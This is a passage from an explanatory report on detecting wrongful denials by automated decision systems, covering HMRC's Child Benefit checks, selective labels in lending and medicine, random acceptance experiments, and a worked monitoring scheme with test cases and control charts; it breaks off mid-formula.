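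Reversals after a finding of ineligibility give a minimum error rate. The Detail reports that claimants in the pilot later overturned about 14% of these findings. In the 2025 rollout, the number found ineligible had fallen about 3% by July, from 9,600 to 9,300. The phone calls may have cleared up many mistakes before HMRC reached a decision. But a family that misses the first letter may also miss the one explaining how to challenge the result, so neither percentage measures how many of the families who didn't reply were eligible.

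HMRC relied on the pilot's success rate when it planned the rollout. Once the payroll check had removed some cases, HMRC found claimants ineligible in 61% of the pilot's enquiries, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. According to the National Audit Office, this high rate confirmed HMRC's rationale for suspending payments immediately. But the rate was high partly because HMRC had ended the payments of people who didn't reply and counted them as ineligible.

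### Staff, savings and complaints

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making. Staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand, following guidance, and other staff interpreted the evidence claimants sent. If their involvement was meaningful, the British rules on automated decisions don't apply.

Staff involvement matters less for detecting errors. In the 2025 rollout, payments were suspended as soon as staff opened an enquiry, which they did based on a data match and a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died. HMRC had decided that the temporary staff couldn't manage the payroll check, which was the main safeguard against a bad match. The match therefore largely determined who lost their payments. Staff had more to judge when a claimant sent in evidence, but they had nothing to interpret if the claimant didn't reply.

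HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, based on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 per claim. The average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children and would receive about £40 a week at 2026-27 rates, so £6,300 is about three years of payments. If the people who never replied had all emigrated, the savings are real. But if 14% of the findings were wrong, as in the pilot before people challenged them, £8.4 million of the total would be money withheld from entitled families, counted in the same way as money saved by stopping fraud.

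HMRC also pointed out that complaints had stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. It expected to pay little more because no complaints were outstanding. Fewer than one in 250 of the families who lost their payments and then passed the checks received compensation. HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and its complaint figures covered all its Child Benefit checks together.

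Parents who have got their payments back have little reason to fill in another form, so there can be few complaints even when there are many mistakes. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, and most of the affected families who phoned probably just wanted their payments restored.

### Checking the state's own records first

The payroll check has the clearest record of the remedies. It removed 13% of the cases in the pilot, and even the simpler version cleared 22% in the rollout. The National Audit Office doesn't give its cost, but skipping it saved HMRC little, because staff had to go back and run a check on all the open cases. Staff need some skill to do it properly. For example, they have to notice gaps in pay and recognise that a company director can stay on a British payroll while living abroad.

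The check can't help people without a British employer. The Detail reports that self-employed people and those on benefits make up most of the cases. HMRC has looked at tax returns, other benefit records, border entry data and credit reference data, but has not yet found another source that reliably improves its residency assessments.

HMRC could have prevented some mistakes without new data. People in Northern Ireland often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, where nobody records their return. Marks reports that HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland during the 2025 rollout and confirmed 744 of them, or 90%, as eligible. HMRC now leaves out of its checks Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and families whose child was born after the suspected absence. It has also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data.

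Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot may have missed the Irish problem because it probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. But 140 cases would have been enough to reveal it if someone had worked out the results for Northern Ireland separately. If 90% of those cases had been eligible, the margin of error would have been about five percentage points, and the contrast with the rest of the country would have been obvious.

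Early figures from the 2026 rollout do not yet show that the new process is any better at picking out ineligible claimants. By July 27, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. It found almost half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in 2025 and notes that the earlier figure includes people whom the payroll check would now remove. Without the 5,327 people the check cleared, the 2025 rate would be about 51%. The rate may also change a good deal as deadlines pass, as it did in early 2026.

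### Paying during an enquiry

HMRC's other main change was to keep paying benefit for the first month. At about £40 a week, paying the 9,300 people found ineligible in 2025 for four more weeks would have cost roughly £1.5 million, or 2.5% of the estimated savings. HMRC could have tried to recover some of that money. Because HMRC suspended everyone immediately, it withheld about £2.3 million over the same four weeks from the 14,400 people who turned out to be eligible.

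The earlier formula leads to the same conclusion. When HMRC suspended the payments in 2025, the chance that a given family was ineligible was about 39%, even if every later finding was correct. Stopping a payment requires a chance above 50% when both mistakes do equal harm (*k* = 1). The 61% found in the pilot would have justified immediate suspension only if *k* was below about 1.6. Officials could reasonably argue that *k* is low for a short suspension when a family has savings, because HMRC backdates the money to eligible families but may never recover it from emigrants. But *k* is not low for a family that needs the money for food that week.

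A suspension can also reach people whom a letter doesn't. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document in which HMRC defended immediate suspension partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". Pearson's case supports this, since she phoned only when the money didn't arrive. The 2026 rules keep this effect by suspending payments after a month without a reply and waiting another month before ending them. People who answer the first letter avoid the suspension, and those who missed it get a warning they are likely to notice.

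### Following up silence and recording it as unknown

Not everyone will call about a missed payment, so staff should also try to reach those who don't. HMRC did this on a small scale when it restarted the checks. It opened 50 new enquiries a week at first, later 100, and staff phoned and texted claimants to offer help and check whether they understood the letters. The National Audit Office doesn't give a cost for these calls. An extra hour of staff time for each of the 9,300 people found ineligible in 2025, at an assumed £50 an hour, would have cost £465,000, less than 1% of the estimated savings.

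Phone calls won't reach everyone either. HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews at the start of the pilot but dropped them because few took part. If a family doesn't answer, confirmation from a school that the child attends every day would be much better evidence than the lack of a reply. HMRC used to make parents get a letter from the school themselves. It could instead ask the school directly, if it had the legal power, though that would take more staff time than sending another text message.

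Recording non-response as "unknown" would cost very little, because it needs only one more category in the case records. Suppose that 5,600 of the people found ineligible in 2025 never replied, the number Marks gave in January. The July results would then look like this:

| Outcome | Cases | Share of closed cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eligible | 14,400 | 61% |
| Ineligible on the evidence | 3,700 | 16% |
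| Unknown | 5,600 | 24% |

On these figures, the true share of ineligible claimants could be between 16% and 39%, assuming that staff judged the other cases correctly. If all 8,600 findings in January and February were made because claimants didn't reply, the lower end would be 3%. HMRC's published figure of 39% is the top of both ranges.

An agency may resist the change because its success rate and savings would look less certain. Officials may also worry about having to keep paying anyone they can't prove has left. But the rule for ending a payment can differ from the rule for recording the outcome. HMRC could still stop paying a family that hadn't answered two letters and several calls, mark the case unknown, and restore the money if the family later proved its claim. Auditors could then take a random sample of the unknown cases and send someone to find out where the families live.

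## Measuring errors when the true outcome is never observed

Auditors can recheck a random sample of denials under most entitlement rules because the rules depend on facts an interviewer can find out, such as where a family lives. But many automated systems base denials on predictions, and the denial can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. When a bank refuses a loan because its model predicts a default, no one sees whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't test a patient's heart because its software rates her as low-risk won't learn what the test would have shown.

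When a bank denies a loan, no investigation can show whether it was right, because the applicant never had a loan to repay. A patient who wasn't tested for a blocked artery either had one that day or didn't, but her file doesn't show which, and a test six months later may not reveal it.

Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid is usually not a wrongful denial in the strict sense, but it is a mistake by the bank's own standard. Missing an illness can be a wrongful denial if the health system owes treatment to anyone who has it.

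### Why the accepted cases look good

The bank's data have selective labels, meaning that they record the true outcome only for the people it accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty for machine learning using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him.

Suppose a bank accepts 6,000 of 10,000 loan applicants and 5,700 of those borrowers repay, so 95% of its approvals were right. The bank's records don't show how many of the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid. If 400 would have, the bank turned away about 7% of all the good borrowers who applied, but if 3,600 would have, it turned away about 39%.

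Lenders rarely find out how misleading their records are, but Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did so by approving 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those the company had chosen in the usual way. If two-thirds of all applicants were poor risks and the company's usual choices were better than chance, then more than two-thirds of the people it refused were poor risks. Selective labels can therefore lead a lender to overestimate how reliable its applicants are, as well as to underestimate it.

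Missing outcomes also distort tests of the model. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen one who defaults. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted borrowers alone, their estimates were typically off by about 0.12.

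Equality of opportunity, a widely used fairness standard, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a lender that checks this only among accepted people will always find a gap of zero, because it accepted all of them. In their simulated loan market, four existing methods left true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points between two groups. Three of the four could take fairness into account, but they could measure it only among accepted borrowers.

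### What the data show without assumptions

Let *q* be the share of applicants whom the bank accepts, *s* the share of those who repay, and *u* the unknown share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The success rate if the bank had accepted everyone is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*u*.

Since *u* lies between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between *qs*, which is the share of all applicants who are accepted and succeed, and *qs* + (1 − *q*), which adds the share refused. The bank in the example has *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.95, so its overall rate is between 57% and 97%.

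The range of possible overall success rates is as wide as the share of people refused, just as the range from appeals is as wide as the share of denials nobody appealed. A bank that refuses only 5% of applicants can estimate its overall success rate to within a range of 5 percentage points. But it still knows nothing about *u*, the success rate refused applicants would have had, which is what a refused applicant would want to know.

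Even with a wide range, we can sometimes prove that one decision rule is better than another. Suppose a scoring model recommends refusing a certain type of applicant, but loan officers can overrule it. Of 1,000 such applicants, the officers accept 600, and 550 repay. Under the assumption most favorable to the model, the other 400 would all have defaulted. Refusing all 1,000 would then have been right 450 times and accepting them all 550 times, so accepting them is the better rule whatever the 400 would have done. If the officers had accepted only 100 and 92 had repaid, we could not prove which rule was better, even though the repayment rate would still be about 92%.

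Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. They assume that every missing outcome matches the existing algorithm's prediction, which is the assumption most favorable to that algorithm. If another algorithm can still be more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap between their acceptance rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been. That could matter in American discrimination cases, which can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

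Liu and colleagues' proof requires some observed successes and some observed failures among every type of person. It doesn't apply if software refuses everyone of a given type and nobody can overrule it. They have not yet tried the method on real data.

### Guessing from similar people

To narrow the range further, an analyst has to assume something about the people refused. Lenders often assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar records, a practice known as reject inference. If accepted borrowers who resemble the 4,000 refused applicants repaid 80% of the time, the bank would estimate that 3,200 of the 4,000 would have repaid. Its overall success rate would then be 89%.

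This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a bank whose staff turn down people with a court judgment for debt, even when the scoring model would accept them. If the data don't include court judgments, these applicants will look like safe borrowers who were wrongly refused. Prejudice can cause the opposite error. If an officer turns down good applicants because of their accents, those applicants might have been more likely to repay than accepted people with similar records.

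Some denied applicants may not resemble anyone who was accepted. Some analysts give extra weight to accepted people from groups that are rarely accepted, so that one borrower from a group with a 10% acceptance rate counts as ten. This doesn't work for a group with an acceptance rate of zero, because it has no accepted members to weight.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested several kinds of reject inference and found that the practice has only "modest potential" to improve a lender's model. They had more success estimating a model's accuracy. Their method starts with a rough probability of default for each refused applicant, such as the lender's current score. It uses these probabilities to simulate an outcome for every refused applicant, then measures the model on everyone, accepted and refused. It repeats this many times and averages the results. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in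 the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01.

Kozodoi and colleagues could verify this big improvement only because Monedo had made 1,967 loans at random. A lender without such a sample could run the same calculation but would not know whether the result was accurate.

### Patients whom nobody tested

Doctors faced this problem long before machine learning. If only patients with worrying symptoms get a definitive test, a study of those patients will give a wrong estimate of how well a cheaper test works on everyone else. Medical statisticians call this verification bias and were publishing corrections for it by 1983.

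Hospital data can make the problem worse by recording untested patients as healthy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same heart condition, and doctors test 80 of the men but only 40 of the women. The records will show twice as many cases among men. A model trained on them will rate women as lower risk and recommend fewer tests for them, so the next records will show the same gap. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes a method that replaces "healthy" with an estimated probability of illness for each untested patient. It reduced the bias in simulations and in a partly simulated task based on hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Chang and Wiens note that the method can't learn anything about patients unlike any who were tested.

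A model can also be worse than useless for untested patients while it appears to work well for tested ones. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this with models that analyze electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The study used emergency visits to an American hospital. In 2,437 of the visits, doctors went on to examine the patient's arteries with a catheter, and in 65,854 the patient had neither this examination nor a stress test.

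Schubert and colleagues trained three models on the catheter patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass operation. The models did well on those patients, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. For the untested patients, the researchers checked the models' scores against deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients the models rated as high-risk were less likely to have a serious event than those rated low-risk.

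The reason is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG gets a catheter only if something else worries the doctor, such as her symptoms or a blood test result. The invented figures below show how this affects the data.

| ECG | Patients | Ill | Ill among tested | Ill among untested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 | 50 of 68 (74%) | 50 of 932 (5%) |
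| Abnormal | 1,000 | 400 | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Among tested patients, a normal ECG goes with a higher risk of illness. A model trained on them therefore predicts higher risk for patients with normal ECGs, even though a normal ECG goes with a lower risk among untested patients.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Schubert and colleagues built separate models for different heart conditions, using data from about 17,000 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their arteries examined. They then applied the models to the untested American patients. Models for three kinds of heart attack still worked, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34% had a serious event within 30 days, compared with 6% of the tenth it scored highest.

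In simulations, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not fix the problem. Reweighting by each patient's true chance of being tested did, but that requires knowing everything the doctors considered when deciding whom to test.

Schubert and colleagues were able to discover the failure because the hospital's data included deaths and heart events for untested patients. These events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, since some missed disease causes no event within a month and some events have other causes. But these flaws are unlikely to explain an AUC as low as 0.38. Other operators could look for similar substitutes. A bank, for example, could check whether the people it refused repaid loans from other lenders, although the terms of those loans may differ and people whom every lender refuses will have no record to check.

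### Strict and lenient decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, the lenient ones approve some applicants whom the strict ones would deny, so those applicants' outcomes can be observed. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random. One officer approves 60 of every 100, and 57 repay. A more lenient colleague approves 80, and 72 repay. Because the assignment is random, both see the same mix of applicants, so the lenient officer's results apply to the whole pool. If every applicant were approved, between 72% and 92% would repay. This range is half as wide as the one from the strict officer's results.

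If the lenient officer also approves everyone the strict one would, the bank can infer that 15 of the 20 extra people approved repay their loans, so the strict officer is turning away a group with a 75% repayment rate.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to test whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The algorithm chose the riskiest of these to jail until it was releasing no more people than a stricter judge would. They then counted how many of the remaining defendants had failed to return to court, so they did not have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

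The method depends on random assignment of cases to officers. If a bank sends its hardest cases to its most experienced officer, the officers' results aren't comparable. The method also provides no information about people whom even the most lenient officer refuses. And if one piece of software makes all the decisions with the same cut-off, there are no more lenient decisions to compare with. The operator could instead compare periods or regions with different cut-offs, though the applicants may have differed as well.

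### When the experts agree

Another approach is to trust experts when they all make the same decision. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014. Only when a worker had opened an investigation did the data record whether the child was removed from home within two years.

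De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. If it gave a case less than a 5% chance of being investigated, they assumed the workers were right not to investigate and recorded that no removal would have been needed. This made little difference to overall accuracy on the real data, because the model rarely predicted a chance that low. It helped much more on partly artificial data in which the workers were right.

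*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a 2026 case study, takes a related approach to patients whose chances of neurological recovery are uncertain. It uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is clear. Where treatment decisions have left the outcome unknown, the researchers ask experts to judge what would have happened. They call these judgments "imperfect but clinically meaningful".

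Judgements that experts agree on may be the best evidence available when an experiment would be unethical, but they are a poor way to find mistaken refusals. Experts may agree only because they share a prejudice or learned the same outdated rule, a risk that De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement is even weaker evidence when software makes the decisions, since two copies of the same program will always agree.

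### How retraining can preserve a mistake

Operators often retrain their models on new data, but retraining can't correct wrongful denials if the new data never include the people the model wrongly refuses.

Suppose the training data for a bank's first model includes only 20 loans to recent immigrants, 12 of which defaulted when a local factory closed. The model starts refusing recent immigrants. The bank retrains it every month on thousands of new loans, but none of them went to recent immigrants, so the 20 old loans remain its only evidence about that group. The people it refuses also lose the chance to build a credit history, which weakens their next application.

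*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) calls this censoring. It can start with unrepresentative data, as here, or with poor-quality data about one group. It can also start when a lender raises its cut-off during a recession, or when the population changes. Censoring isn't always a mistake, because the group may really be a bad risk, but the lender will never find out whether it is.

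Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model over 12 rounds, with 100 new applicants in each. One group made up 15% of the population, and the researchers removed its successful borrowers from the starting data. The table shows the results for one of the eight versions of the simulation.

| Simulated lender | AUC on accepted people | True AUC | Group's approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
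| Complete starting data | 0.779 | 0.777 | 59% |
| Group's successes missing | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0% |
| Successes missing, 1% random acceptance | 0.783 | 0.738 | 15% |

The lender that refused the entire group appeared to have a slightly better model than the lender that treated the group properly. When the lender did not correct for the censoring, the AUC on accepted people was higher than the true AUC in all eight versions.

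Decisions can also change the population that a model makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this problem with that of unobserved outcomes. It includes an example in which everyone the model accepts succeeds, so the operator would have no failures to learn from.

### Accepting some people at random

The most direct remedy is to accept a small random sample of the people the system would refuse and record the outcomes. Suppose a lender turns down 50,000 people a year, picks 500 of them at random and lends to them anyway. If 60 repay, the repayment rate is 12%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/500), or about 2.8 percentage points. The lender can estimate that about 6,000 of the 50,000 would have repaid, with the true number probably between 4,600 and 7,400.

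This calculation doesn't assume that refused applicants resemble accepted ones or that the experts were right. But the lender has to make the loans on its normal terms and find out what happened to all 500. If many people turn the offer down, the result applies only to those who would take it.

Refusing all 500 was sensible if nothing could have distinguished the 60 good borrowers in advance, so a 12% success rate doesn't mean that 12% of the refusals were unreasonable. But suppose that 80 of the 500 had been refused for having a short credit history, and 40 of those 80 repaid. Their success rate is 50%, compared with 5% for the other 420, so the lender should look at that group again. It should choose such groups before seeing the results, or confirm the finding in a new sample, because a search through enough groups will turn up one that did well by chance.

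A South African lender ran such an experiment with 787 applicants whom it had rejected under its normal criteria but whom its staff did not consider hopeless risks. It approved some of them at random. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, found that these loans appeared to be profitable, which suggests the lender had been refusing customers it could have made money from. Its ordinary records could not have shown this. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* (2015), the loans were still much less profitable than those to more creditworthy applicants, so the lender was right about who was riskier.

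Random acceptance can also correct a model, though it may work slowly if the lender accepts only a small share of refused applicants. In the simulation by Chien and colleagues, accepting 1% of refused applicants at random recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but the censored group's approval rate reached only 15%. Correction is even harder for small groups because a random sample includes few of their members. If a lender refuses 100 people in each round, one of whom belongs to the censored group, a 1% sample will include a member of that group about once every 100 rounds. With 50,000 refusals a year and the same percentages, the sample would include five members a year, which is still too few to estimate the group's success rate.

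Valdrighi and colleagues go further by building the search for information into the model. Their algorithm predicts the missing outcomes, and training penalises it if the people it refuses become too different from those it accepts. It therefore accepts more applicants whose outcomes are uncertain. In the simulated loan market, it reduced the true gap between groups to 3 percentage points, from at least 30 with the existing methods. But the lender's average resources grew from 1,000 units to only about 1,250, compared with roughly 1,630 under the other methods. In a simulation of school admissions, the algorithm matched the best result but still missed its fairness target.

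The theory behind this algorithm requires everyone to have some chance of acceptance. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried a version that always refused anyone whose chance was below 25%, and in the loan market it left a gap of only 5 points. That is encouraging for lenders who won't consider the riskiest applicants, but it comes from a simple simulation that describes each borrower by a credit score from 1 to 10.

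### When a random acceptance does harm

Whether random acceptance is ethical depends mostly on what happens to the people who turn out to be bad choices. An employer can interview some of the candidates its software rejected, and the worst result is usually a wasted hour. A hospital can offer an ECG or a check-up to some patients not selected by a model. Sampling of this kind is close to harmless, as long as the extra people don't take places from others who need them more.

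A loan can harm the borrower. In the earlier example, 440 of the 500 borrowers fail to repay. They may lose money and find it harder to borrow again. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 people approved at random fell seriously behind, although the company would have accepted some of them anyway. Chien and colleagues add that people may take a loan offer as a sign that the lender believes they can repay.

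The evidence on what happens to borrowers is mixed. In the South African experiment, Karlan and Zinman found more employment and less hunger among those who got loans, even though the market's real interest rates were around 200% a year. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that these borrowers also felt more stress. In Manila, another lender randomly accepted some marginal applications from small businesses. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts*, Karlan and Zinman describe the effects as "diffuse, heterogeneous, and surprising". There was some evidence of higher profits, but the businesses seem to have increased them by cutting workers. Both lenders chose from marginal applicants, so neither experiment shows what would happen to the riskiest applicants.

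Other decisions are poorly suited to random selection. A catheter examination is invasive, so a hospital should start with a safer test. If a court released defendants at random, its mistakes could harm other people. Approving benefits at random is harmless only if the agency doesn't later demand the money back. For most benefits, random approval is unnecessary because rechecking the facts would show whether a denial was wrong.

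Another objection is that a lottery treats people unequally, since two people with identical records may get different answers. Chien and colleagues suggest that in criminal justice this could violate the US Constitution. The objection seems weaker when the lottery only adds acceptances, because the people it doesn't pick are no worse off than before, and the lender can still give them the original reason for their refusal. A lottery that refused people who would otherwise qualify would be much harder to defend.

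Lenders can reduce the harm by making smaller loans, though someone who repays €200 might not have repaid €2,000. They can also promise not to report missed payments to credit agencies, but borrowers who know this may be less careful about paying. Chien and colleagues also tested recourse, telling refused applicants what they could change to get accepted. This gives people more control, and in the version in the table it raised the group's approval rate to 42%. But it doesn't help people who can't make the change, and some changes improve a score without making anyone more likely to repay.

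Perhaps the simplest precaution is to leave out the riskiest applicants, as the South African lender did. Suppose the lender with 50,000 refusals excludes the 20,000 applicants with the lowest scores and draws its 500 from the other 30,000. It will harm fewer people, but its estimate will cover only those 30,000. Among the 20,000 excluded, the number who would have repaid could be anything from 0 to 20,000, and the lender should publish that range alongside its estimate.

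## A monitoring scheme worked through with numbers

Unlike a lender, a benefits agency can usually find out whether its refusals were mistakes. The difficulty is choosing which checks to pay for, because each misses some wrongful denials. People disagree about which affordable combination would find most of them early.

In this invented example, an agency decides 400,000 cases a year and denies 100,000 of them. Of those denials, 40,000 are cases it closed because the person didn't answer a letter, and 6,000 of those people (15%) were entitled to the benefit. Another 2,000 entitled people are among the other 60,000 denials, so 8% of all denials are wrong, though the agency doesn't know this. The benefit is €150 a month, and an hour of staff time costs €50.

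| Check | Data | Alarm rule | Owner | Yearly cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Test cases | 300 invented claimants with known right answers | Any unexplained mismatch blocks the release | Lawyers outside the software team | €60,000 | Situations nobody thought of |
| Weekly rates | Denials, non-response and contacts in ten groups | A rate above its control limit | Agency analysts | €26,000 | Faults present since the first day |
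| Random recheck | 100 denials a month, with interviews | 17 or more errors in a month | Outside auditor | €300,000 | Rare faults |
| Follow-up calls | Everyone who didn't reply | Over 20% of those reached are entitled | Caseworkers outside the fraud team | €667,000 | People without a working number |
| Record matching | Tax and school records | A group has twice the average share of entitled people who get nothing | National statistics office | €95,000 | People missing from the records |

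The total is about €1.15 million, or €11.50 per denial. More than half of it pays for phone calls.

### Test cases with known answers

A test case is an invented claimant whose correct result someone has worked out from the law. The agency runs all 300 through its software before launch and after every change to the law or the code.

One test case might be a disabled woman with a job, because Medicaid counts only half the earnings of some disabled people. Michigan denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis, in September 2025. Her lawyer thinks the state's system failed to register her disability and therefore used the wrong income formula, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. A test case would have caught a mistake in the formula, but it could have missed a mistake in how Noon's records reached the system,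 because a tester enters the disability correctly.

American states have used such tests. CMS's *Round 1 Test Case Guidance* (2014) offered them 100 cases and required at least three for each of six or seven scenarios. States compared their results with an answer key based on their own rules, explained every mismatch and described how they would correct errors. An independent body had to certify the results. CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Review Pilots Round 1 Test Case FAQ’s* (2014) encouraged states with a new release due to wait and test the new system, but didn't require states that had already run their cases to repeat them.

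One required scenario was a household whose members qualified in different categories. Nine years later, 30 states reported a fault affecting such households. According to America's Essential Hospitals, their software made automatic renewal decisions for whole households, ignoring members' different income limits. A child could lose coverage because a parent earned too much. The 2014 cases were new applications, so they didn't test renewals.

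Whoever writes the answers should work from the statute. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes several successful tests of software that encodes French law. Mlang, which runs the French tax code, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers wrote for 2018. A version of the family-benefit rules in Catala, a programming language for legislation, matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another benefits calculator. But agreement with an official simulator can't reveal the simulator's mistakes. Australia's employment department had that problem when it tested its penalty software against business rules that omitted a step the law required.

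*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes experts writing test cases that cover ordinary situations, borderline ones and exceptions to exceptions, then rerunning the tests whenever the rules change. The tests still cover only situations the experts thought of.

The agency can widen its tests by comparing pairs of nearly identical claimants, a method that *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) applied to tax. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) describes two taxpayers who differ only in whether their spouse is blind. The one with the blind spouse should get the larger deduction, and a tester can check this without knowing the right tax bill for either. If a benefit has only an upper income limit, earning €1 less should never turn an approval into a refusal. A computer can try thousands of such pairs, but the comparison won't reveal an error if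 both answers are wrong in the same way.

### Control charts for weekly rates

A control chart compares each week's rate with limits calculated from a period when things were running normally. Analysts usually put the limits three standard deviations above and below the average.

The invented agency decides about 7,700 cases a week and denies 25%. The standard deviation of the weekly denial rate is √(0.25 × 0.75/7,700), or about 0.5 percentage points, so the upper limit, set three standard deviations above 25%, is 26.5%.

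Suppose an update makes the software misread part-time workers' payslips and wrongly deny 60 more people a week. The overall denial rate rises to only 25.8%, which is within the limit. But if the agency decides 600 part-time workers' cases a week, their denial rate jumps from 25% to 35%. Their limit is 30.3%, so their chart would almost certainly give an alarm in the first week. The fault causes only 3% of all denials, too few to set off the recheck's alarm. Still, there is a 95% chance that a month's sample of 100 includes at least one of these wrongful denials, and an interviewer could then trace the cause.

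More charts bring more false alarms. Checking three rates in ten groups every week gives 1,560 readings a year, of which about two would exceed the upper limit by chance, few enough for an agency to investigate.

Slow changes are harder to catch. In Michigan, enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years, KFF Health News reports. The state cites post-pandemic renewals, changed circumstances and moves to other categories. The former head of a mental health association found the fall odd because people usually leave that category only when they die or recover. If the agency had updated its chart's baseline every few months, such a slow decline might not have triggered an alarm, so the agency should also compare each rate with its level several years earlier.

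American regulators tracked similar rates after April 2023, when states resumed ending people's Medicaid coverage after a pandemic pause. CMS (2023) reviewed call-centre performance, application times and the share of people who lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. Becker's *27 states with concerning rates of procedural Medicaid terminations, per CMS* reports that CMS warned 36 states. PBS's *Federal officials raise concerns about long call center wait times* reports that in the 16 states warned about their call centres, callers waited 25 minutes on average and 29% hung up.

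The letters went out on August 9 but used figures for May, which is a long delay for an alarm. The National Health Law Program complains in *Unwinding Call Center Data Shows Ongoing Problems* that most states' call centres had not improved by July and August. The July figures predate the letters, so they can't show that the warnings failed.

Agencies can also track how many people they remove and soon readmit. More than 25 million people lost Medicaid during this process, but enrolment fell by only about 13 million. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unwinding Watch* cites this gap as a sign that many of those removed were still eligible and soon re-enrolled. The gap isn't a count of wrongful terminations, because new people also joined and some who returned may have become eligible again.

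### HMRC's calls, week by week

The National Audit Office published HMRC's unaudited weekly figures for its 2025 Child Benefit checks. They allow a rough test of whether a chart would have helped.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls per active enquiry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| August 11 | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8% |
| August 18 | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9.2% |
| August 25 | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 6.6% |
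| September 1 | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 4.8% |
| September 8 | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0% |
| September 15 | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3% |
| September 22 | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7% |
| September 29 | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0% |
| October 6 | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 11.9% |
| October 13 | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8% |
| October 20 | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 12.9% |
| October 27 | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16.0% |

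The first six weeks can serve as a baseline, with an average rate of 7.1%. The formula used for the invented agency doesn't suit these data, because its limits are so narrow that three of the six baseline weeks fall outside them. This probably happens because one worried parent may call several times.

A common alternative, the individuals chart, bases its limit on how much the rate usually changes from week to week. The average weekly change during the baseline period is 2.4 points, so the upper limit is 7.1 + 2.66 × 2.4, or about 13.4%. The rate for the week of September 29 is just below this limit, and the first alarm comes in the week of October 27.

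Another alternative, the Laney chart, also takes account of the number of enquiries. Its upper limit is

*p̄* + 3*s*√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*),

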